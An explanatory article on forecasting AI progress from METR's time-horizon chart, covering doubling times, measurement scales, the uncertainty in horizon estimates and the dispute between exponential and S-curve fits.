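# Extrapolating AI progress: where trend forecasts go wrong and how to make sound ones

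## How a trend becomes a forecast

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly rely on extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data to times or values not yet observed. A forecaster plots some measure of AI progress over time, fits a line and finds the date at which the line reaches a level of interest, such as the ability to do a month of a software engineer's work or to run a research project unaided. Since 2025, many such forecasts have started from a single chart from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own.

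There are two main kinds of measure to plot. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which people were extrapolating well before METR's chart existed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that the compute used for AI training doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Compute is easy to count, but it is an input, so knowing how much went into a model isn't enough to tell what the model can do.

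Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, models score by fixing real faults in open-source software. Benchmarks are hard to use for a long trend line because scores cannot rise above 100%. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates strong models from one another. Researchers then write a harder one, on which scores start near the bottom again. No single ordinary benchmark has a scale wide enough to compare a 2019 model with a 2025 model, and Kwa and colleagues designed the METR measure largely to avoid this problem.

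### Doubling and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time, the time such a quantity takes to double, is the handiest way to describe its speed. If H₀ is the value at the start and d is the doubling time, the value after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Small differences in the doubling time d compound quickly. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows roughly tenfold.

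On an ordinary axis an exponential runs along the floor for most of its length and then shoots upward, which makes it hard to judge by eye. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step upward stands for multiplication by the same factor. The gap between two seconds and four seconds takes up as much of the page as the gap between four hours and eight. An exponential becomes a straight line on such an axis, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. Extending it takes no more than a ruler. To find how long the quantity needs to reach some target T, turn the formula round:

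t = d × log₂(T/H₀).

The logarithm counts the doublings that lie between the starting value and the target, and d turns that count into months.

### How METR builds its chart

METR plots a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Estimating a time horizon takes a good deal of work with people before any AI model is tested.

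The original collection held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as judging from four file names which file is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour. One of the longest tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of these tasks and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average based on ratios, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. The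 researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and work step by step. In the original study, each agent tried each task about eight times, and a program marked each try pass or fail.

Models usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, with a stretch in between where results are mixed. To summarise that pattern, METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped slide from near-certain success to near-certain failure, to the results against the logarithm of task length. In the notation of Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of the paper, the chance of success is

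p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately to each agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a twelve-minute task and, by the same formula, about a 14% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

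Each model then becomes one dot on the chart, with its horizon on a logarithmic vertical axis and its release date on the horizontal axis. The slope of a straight line fitted to the dots gives the doubling time.

METR explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page with the live chart, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

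### The chart since March 2025

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at around 50 minutes. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had the shortest, at about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of approximately seven months over the whole period. The endpoints alone give nearly the same answer. Going from two seconds to 50 minutes is a factor of 1,500, or 10.6 doublings, and six years divided by 10.6 is a little under seven months.

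The paper also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, and which speed to use has been in question ever since. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave three doubling times: about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as on the old tasks, though METR kept the old estimates for the oldest models, which it could not easily test again. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024, from 109 to 89. Much of that change came from the new task set, on which some older models scored lower than before and some newer ones higher, making the trend line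 steeper. But the choice of starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. On the same chart, the doubling time is six and a half months if the line begins in 2019 and under three if it begins in 2024.

Meanwhile, few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the models. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its live chart that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November 2026 update added new, much longer tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

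### One extrapolation, worked through

Suppose we want to forecast when a model will reach a time horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour (METR's later estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 60 minutes). Since log₂(167) ≈ 7.4, the horizon had to double about 7.4 times to reach one month.

At seven months per doubling, the wait is 52 months and ends in mid-2029, within the range of late 2028 to early 2031 that Kwa and colleagues gave in the first version of their paper. At four months per doubling, the date is autumn 2027. At 3.6 months, it is mid-2027, more than a year before the paper's range begins. The table also includes the fastest slope from January 2026, and its last column repeats the calculation starting from the 27 hours of November 2026, which leaves only 2.6 doublings.

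| Doubling time | Wait for 7.4 doublings | Date, from 1 hour in March 2025 | Date, from 27 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | July 2029 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | 30 months | September 2027 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 27 months | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | 21 months | January 2027 | July 2027 |

The forecast date depends much more on the slope than on the starting value. Each month added to the doubling time delays the date by 7.4 months. If the true horizon in March 2025 was half an hour instead of one hour, the target is one doubling further away, which adds seven months on the slowest trend and under three on the fastest. The slope matters even more for distant targets. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 11 doublings from one hour, and at that distance the gap between forecasts using seven-month and 3.6-month doubling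 times grows from two years to three.

The slope is also the better measured of the two quantities. If a batch of tasks happens to be easy for AI, it raises every model's horizon together, so the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. These results address errors in measuring a given period, not the choice of which period to extrapolate from.

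The most recent stretch isn't automatically the right one to extend, either. If the 89-day slope, which is fitted to the latest and steepest points, is extended from March 2025, the horizon reaches a working month at the start of January 2027. Public models were at 27 hours in late November 2026, so the horizon would have to grow sixfold in about six weeks. The comparison is rough, because the 27 hours come from new tasks and the one-hour starting point from old ones, but the 89-day line seems too steep and the seven-month line much too shallow.

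### Why extrapolate at all

Forecasting from causes instead of trends is hard because nobody has a worked-out theory of how a given amount of money, hardware and ingenuity produces a given ability. A forecaster has to estimate each cause and then guess how they combine, and can make errors at every step. A trend line already includes their combined effect. When a mechanism is poorly understood but its output has followed a steady trend for years, extending that trend is often the best simple guide, and anyone who expects a break should explain what will cause it.

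There is some evidence that the METR trend can support a forecast. The line stayed close to straight while AI went from completing snippets of text to carrying out research projects of several hours. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend to only the models of 2023 to 2025, leaving out the very short tasks, and found that when extended backwards it agreed with the trend since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a reanalysis of METR's data, treats the clarity of the line across very different kinds of task as a sign that it measures something real. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an article critical of the chart's popularity.

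Such forecasts are also specific enough to be shown wrong quickly, which is a virtue because errors in vaguer forecasts can go unnoticed. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the long-run trend to predict a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

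A good record, though, supports only the claim that the line will continue. People usually want to know whether a company can hand its software projects to AI, or what will happen to jobs. Answering those questions from the chart takes a longer argument, with five premises.

1. The vertical axis tracks capability, so that a higher number means a more able model.
2. The shape of the curve is known.
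3. Whatever has been driving the curve will go on driving it until the forecast date.
4. Models that pass the test tasks can do the corresponding real work.
5. Once models can do the work, the effects on society follow.

Each of these can fail while the other four hold. Equal steps along the axis might not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve might be the early part of an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then levels off. The causes of the trend might not last if, for example, developers could no longer afford to keep multiplying their spending on compute. Skill on tasks that a program can mark might not carry over to work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's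 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful in the November 2026 tests. Finally, a capable model changes little in firms that do not use it.

Forecasts differ in how many of the five premises they need. A forecast of the number METR will publish in 2028 requires only that the forecaster has chosen the right curve and that the causes of the trend last. It can be correct even if the number means nothing outside the test. A forecast that AI will handle month-long software projects in ordinary companies also requires that the measure on the chart's axis tracks capability and that test results transfer to real work. Only claims about employment, economic growth or political power need all five premises, and these claims attract most of the attention. A forecaster who gives each premise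 an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance that all five hold at about 33%.

That figure is the chance that the argument holds as stated, not the chance that its conclusion comes true by the given date. A premise can be wrong because progress is faster than it assumes, and the conclusion may then come true sooner. For example, anyone who trusted the seven-month doubling time in the spring of 2025 was wrong about the trend, and the 3.6-month doubling time moves the forecast date for tasks that take a person a working month two years earlier.

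## What the vertical axis measures

Anyone who reads a forecast off METR's chart treats the height of each dot as an amount of capability. People who conclude from the chart that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, are comparing distances along the axis. For those comparisons to be valid, the axis must not only rank models correctly but also show the same difference in capability as the same distance at the top and at the bottom.

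### Ranks and distances

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the gaps between them, like the finishing order of a race. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences anywhere on the scale, so warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C. But the zero of an interval scale may be arbitrary, so a value twice as large doesn't imply twice as much of the thing measured; for example, water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C.

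A benchmark score works well as a count of solved tasks but less well as a measure of ability. Suppose one model improves from 2% to 4% and another from 10% to 12%. Both gain two points, but the first doubles its successes while the second increases its successes by only a fifth. Statisticians often compare such changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success.

| Rise in score | Gain in log-odds |
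|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 50% to 52% | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 0.71 |

On the log-odds scale, the rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as the rise from 10% to 20%, and three and a half times as large as the rise from 10% to 12%. A series of models that gained 0.7 in log-odds with every release would score roughly 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 58% and 73%. On a chart of raw scores, this steady progress would look like very little improvement followed by a sudden surge.

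Log-odds are also a convention, but there is a reason to use them. If the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, a given gain in ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on every task. That equation is an assumption, and real models and tasks may not fit it.

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A score has to be linked to what the test measures, and that in turn to the capability people care about. Loose links are enough to rank test-takers, but measuring the distance between them requires both links to be close to laws of nature. A student who scores six marks in a maths test is probably better at maths than a classmate who scores four, but it doesn't follow that the student is 50% better.

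Lewis finds the same gap in measures that look more exact. Chess-style ratings give true odds of winning, but a model that outscores another on coding problems 1,000 times out of 1,001 is not a thousand times better at coding. A language model's error in predicting text is also an exact number, but halving it doesn't mean the model is twice as clever, just as reacting twice as fast doesn't mean a person is twice as clever.

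This argument undermines many claims about AI progress, but not a forecast of the time horizon itself, which needs only a regular trend. A straight line on this axis doesn't show that capability is growing at the line's rate. The argument also removes one possible reason for preferring a particular axis. A trend that is straight on one axis bends on another, so the case for extending it has to rest on how regular the data have been.

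### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to METR's chart is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. It rests on item response theory, the branch of statistics that test designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. The formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

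where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula. With a slope of 1, a model exactly level with the benchmark scores 50%. One unit above, it scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%.

Epoch knows only the scores, so it works backwards to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. The scores form a table of about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, with most cells empty. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale without having taken the same test. This avoids the problem of saturation.

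METR's formula has nearly the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of task length in place of D. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, METR anchors its scale to human working time, which is measured outside the test, while Epoch's scale has no outside anchor. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes its units harder to interpret.

A higher ECI means that a model tends to do better across benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch's early version put GPT-5 at 2.7, and the current one puts it at 150, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100. Differences between scores are more informative, but they depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow S-curves that differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores only show how models rank.

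Lewis doesn't think a different curve would change the broad picture much. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep as earlier ones on average, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the newest models do best. This change in the tests could partly explain the ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The fitted slopes should in principle correct for steeper benchmarks, but only if the assumed curve is right.

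### Is a two-hour model twice as able?

Task length in minutes has a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon. Lewis illustrates this with Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, which have estimated horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5.

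Progress looks much less dramatic when measured by the share of METR's tasks that models pass. Lewis found that the horizon doubles with about every six percentage points added to that share, so a roughly steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in minutes. One possible reason is that the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A textbook exercise that takes a doctoral student an hour might take a beginner months. If so, the exponential reflects how humans slow down on hard tasks, and AI ability may be rising closer to linearly.

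The figures alone don't show which description is right. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a forecaster interested in how much work a model could take over has a reason to prefer minutes. In either case, "AI can do exponentially longer tasks" is a fair summary of METR's results, but concluding that "AI is getting exponentially smarter" requires an argument beyond the chart.

### Unequal doublings

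METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data, with 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their starting point was a version of the formula in which every AI has the same slope:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t.

Here α is the AI's ability and t is the human time. The modified formula replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The curve can steepen or flatten but never fall, so a longer task can't count as easier on average. All 26 AIs share one spline. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline to each AI, which did no better than the simple formula.

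A second version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the tendency of repeated tries to have the same result. An AI's tries at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, but if the tries were independent, this would have happened in only about 60%. Eight tries at one task therefore provide much less information than one try at each of eight tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the two models' predictions on kinds of task left out of the fitting. Both models beat the simple formula on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and for the strongest AIs the curves nearly coincide.

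The reason is a flat stretch in the spline. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer, while elsewhere difficulty rises in nearly a straight line. That stretch covers almost four doublings of the time horizon, so even on METR's own tasks, equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in ability. A small gain can move a model across much of the stretch, which means the rise from four minutes to 15 was a smaller advance than it looks on METR's chart.

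None of this makes the growth disappear. The formula contains no release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential trend in horizons plotted against release date. When they rescaled the fitted abilities, α, to match METR's axis, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good plot of ability in log-odds, with labels in minutes that are somewhat off in the middle. This partly answers Lewis about the first link, from scores to what the test measures, but it does not strengthen the link from METR's tasks to capability in general.

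The flat stretch is also a reason for caution about longer tasks, because the roughly straight relation may not continue beyond the 30 hours or so that the data cover. A modest gain in ability will carry horizons from a working week to a working month if difficulty barely rises over that range, but horizons will stall if it rises steeply, even if models keep improving as fast as ever. A forecast that runs from 27 hours to 167 is almost entirely beyond the data.

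### How uncertain a single horizon is

METR gives each horizon a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by randomly resampling its tasks and results many times, refitting the curve each time, and taking the middle 95% of the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a lead researcher on the original paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that the true figure could just as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

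*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the harsher criticism that the intervals are too wide to separate even models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart.

Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. But Opus 4.6 arrived soon afterwards with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra reports that its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection was close to saturated. No task was longer than 30 hours and the model failed few of them, so there was little data to show how long tasks would have to be for its success rate to fall to one half.

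Near that limit the method can behave oddly. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only improve the record, but the estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so the few careless failures there had flattened the curve and moved its 50% point, the estimated horizon, to longer tasks.

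A handful of tasks can matter just as much. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing a few machine-learning problems on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

The human times also contain errors. METR had no usable human timing for 29% of its tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The gap is widest among the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Barry estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

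Such errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times. Some tasks are in that group because someone overestimated their times, so as a group they are probably shorter than listed. Barry's rough correction lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. By contrast, METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

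These ranges are more useful to a forecaster when converted into time. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The uncertainty looks hopelessly large in hours, but it is tolerable in a forecast for 2035. In a forecast for next year, it is about as large as the progress being predicted.

### The 80% horizon

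Many readers prefer METR's 80% horizon because a 50% chance of success is of limited use, but it is less well supported. Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstates the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten.

The argument depends on what "80% success on one-hour tasks" means. It could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss calls the typical case, or to a task picked at random from all those of that length, the marginal case. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty, but half of one-hour tasks are easier than that by three units of log-odds and half are harder by the same amount. It passes the easy ones 99% of the time and the hard ones 17%, so its success rate over all of them is 58%. The overall rate is below 80% because the easy tasks can raise success by at most 20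 points, while the hard ones can lower it by much more. At 50% the gains and losses are equal, so the two definitions agree.

Someone who delegates a task without knowing how hard it will be needs the marginal figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original paper gave an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss put the typical figure at 21 minutes and the marginal figure at 0.8 minutes.

Kwa replied that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition, because it fits the curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy. Moss accepted that describing METR's figure as the typical one had been wrong. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons for recent AIs about twice as *long* as METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Moss took the listed human times as exact. If an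 expert wrongly lists a four-hour task at one hour, it looks like an unusually hard one-hour task, which makes the spread in difficulty seem larger than it is.

We would need better data on human times to decide between them. Until then, the factor of ten is one estimate at the pessimistic end, and the 80% horizon is too uncertain for a manager to use in deciding which tasks to hand over. The correction has a smaller effect on dates. Moss says it shifts timelines by no more than about a year, although under the plain exponential trend, Moss's own date for a one-month horizon at 80% success moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

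### Why the slope survives

METR defends the chart by saying it was never meant to measure single models exactly. In a note for METR, Kwa names the long-run slope, and the date it implies for a one-month horizon, as the most important results. Task lengths in the collection span a factor of about 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three is small by comparison.

The dispute over Opus 4.6's time horizon affects the one-year trend much more than the seven-year trend. Growth from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to 12 hours in early 2026 amounts to 14.4 doublings in seven years, or one every 5.8 months. With the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time is 6.2 months, about 5% longer. Over the single year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the doubling time is 3.3 months. With the lower figure it is 4.2 months, over a quarter longer.

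The November 2026 reanalysis supports the defence more systematically. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, including for tasks that few or no people had completed. This widened the models' confidence intervals by 14% but hardly changed the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length could still change the slope. The economist Tom Cunningham, Kwa's colleague at METR, has pointed out that most long tasks lack human timings, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025. If experts guess too high, recent growth looks faster than it was. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the opposite direction, which can't be tested with the public data. METR may have had its stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than the others, making long tasks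 look shorter than they are and hiding some of the growth.

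## Which curve the data support

A forecaster who trusts the slope of METR's chart still has to choose a shape for the future part of the curve. The straight line on the logarithmic axis might continue, bend down and level off, or bend upward. These curves can look almost identical before the bend.

### Three curves with the same beginning

An exponential, H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), has a constant doubling time d. An S-curve, or sigmoid, adds a ceiling:

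H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and begins to slow.

Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to H ≈ K × e^(r(t − m)), an ordinary exponential. The percentage by which the S-curve falls below this exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling the gap is 5%, too small to detect in horizons that are uncertain by a factor of two. At the inflection point the gap is 50%.

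Early data can't be used to determine the ceiling either. Raising K tenfold and moving m later by ln(10)/r leaves the reduced formula unchanged. If horizons double every seven months, a curve with a ceiling of 20 hours begins the same way as one with a ceiling of 200 hours and an inflection point 23 months later. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data. When the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in them can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

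In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple version adds a squared term to the straight line:

log₂ H(t) = a + bt + ct².

When c is zero, this is an exponential with a doubling time of 1/b. When c is positive, the doubling time is 1/(b + 2ct), which shrinks as t grows. A more extreme version is the hyperbola H(t) = A/(s − t), which becomes infinite at the date s. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes superexponential growth.

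In the original METR paper, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola did. They also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) put the inflection point at a very different date, 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, choosing the curve with the smallest average squared error.

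The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The units must be squared minutes, so the typical miss was about five minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. Both figures are in-sample, so they measure how well each curve matches the models used to fit it. The S-curve has an advantage in any such comparison because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two.

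A bigger problem is the choice of minutes. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where an error counts according to its ratio, not its size. The two methods give opposite verdicts on which errors matter:

| Error in the fitted curve | In squared minutes | In squared doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 at 1 minute instead of 2 seconds | 0.9 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 190 minutes instead of 173 | 289 | 0.02 |

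The first error is a factor of 30 and the second is under 10%, but the second counts about 300 times as much when errors are measured in squared minutes. A curve chosen this way mostly follows the five models from 2025, and the previous six years hardly affect the fit. On METR's original tasks, the 2025 models had horizons of 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. That is close to a steady rise in minutes per month, which is also what the middle of an S-curve looks like.

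Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes. The difference between missing by five minutes and missing by 18 is negligible compared with that range, so it is weak evidence for one growth law over another.

### Capability as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They divide a model's capability into a base ability, which comes from training on large amounts of text and from ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning ability, which comes from training the model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI introduced the second kind of training with o1-preview in September 2024. In their model the two abilities multiply:

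horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time. Reasoning ability is zero for models without reasoning training, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. Multiplying the two abilities is a natural assumption, since reasoning is useless without a competent base model and makes a good one much better. When Ge and colleagues fitted this model, the inflection point fell on 21 November 2024 for base ability and on 6 June 2026, then four months away, for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

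Their theorem covers a simplified case with k components, whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Here x is time, α is the gap between inflection points, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's formula. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After the last one, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

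With three components, the product first grows like e^(3x). Once the first component has levelled off, it grows like e^(2x), and after the second, like e^x. The doubling time is then one and a half times and finally three times its original length. Until the last component levels off, a short stretch of the curve looks exponential because at least one component is still growing fast, and a reader can't tell from the product alone that few growing components are left.

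However, the theorem doesn't match METR's record very well, because its growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024. The fitted two-part model avoids this problem by letting reasoning appear partway through. But if new components can appear, k is no longer fixed, and the mathematics doesn't limit how many will follow. Ge and colleagues accept this. They say that forecasting continued exponential growth amounts to forecasting further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, and that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect them.

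They also report that the two-part model had an average squared error of 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials, and take this as support for the S-curves. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had fitted the exponential version to the passes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons in minutes. That is why its error was eight times the 340 of METR's plain exponential, even though it becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero.

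Ge and colleagues themselves call such comparisons unfair. They say that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, that the multiplicative assumption needs much more testing, and that two components are probably too few. Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they again say they are not making a rigorous forecast of their own.

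### The plateau that didn't hold

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling that the single curve implies. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, the models among the 15 released just before and just after the inflection date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling should lie between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15, had already passed that ceiling when METR charted it at 4 hours 49 minutes on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date.

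That estimate alone might not have been decisive, because the lower end of its interval was below two hours. But on 20 February 2026, 11 days after the preprint's date, METR added an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra quotes an interval for it whose lower end, 5.3 hours, is still well above the ceiling.

The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, used this as his main example of S-curves that people had predicted too early. He also cited solar power, where official energy forecasts showed new installations levelling off year after year while installations kept growing at the old rate. United Nations projections have repeatedly shown falling birth rates flattening out, but the rates have kept falling, though the decline may by now have ended in South Korea. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but it is a mistake to assume that the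 end will come at about the time someone fits the curve.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often a predicted plateau turns out to be real. His essay also includes a counterexample, the airspeed record. Several generations of aircraft engine, each with its own S-curve, kept raising the record until it stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody was willing to pay for the next technology. This is a small example of the product theorem in which the series of components ends.

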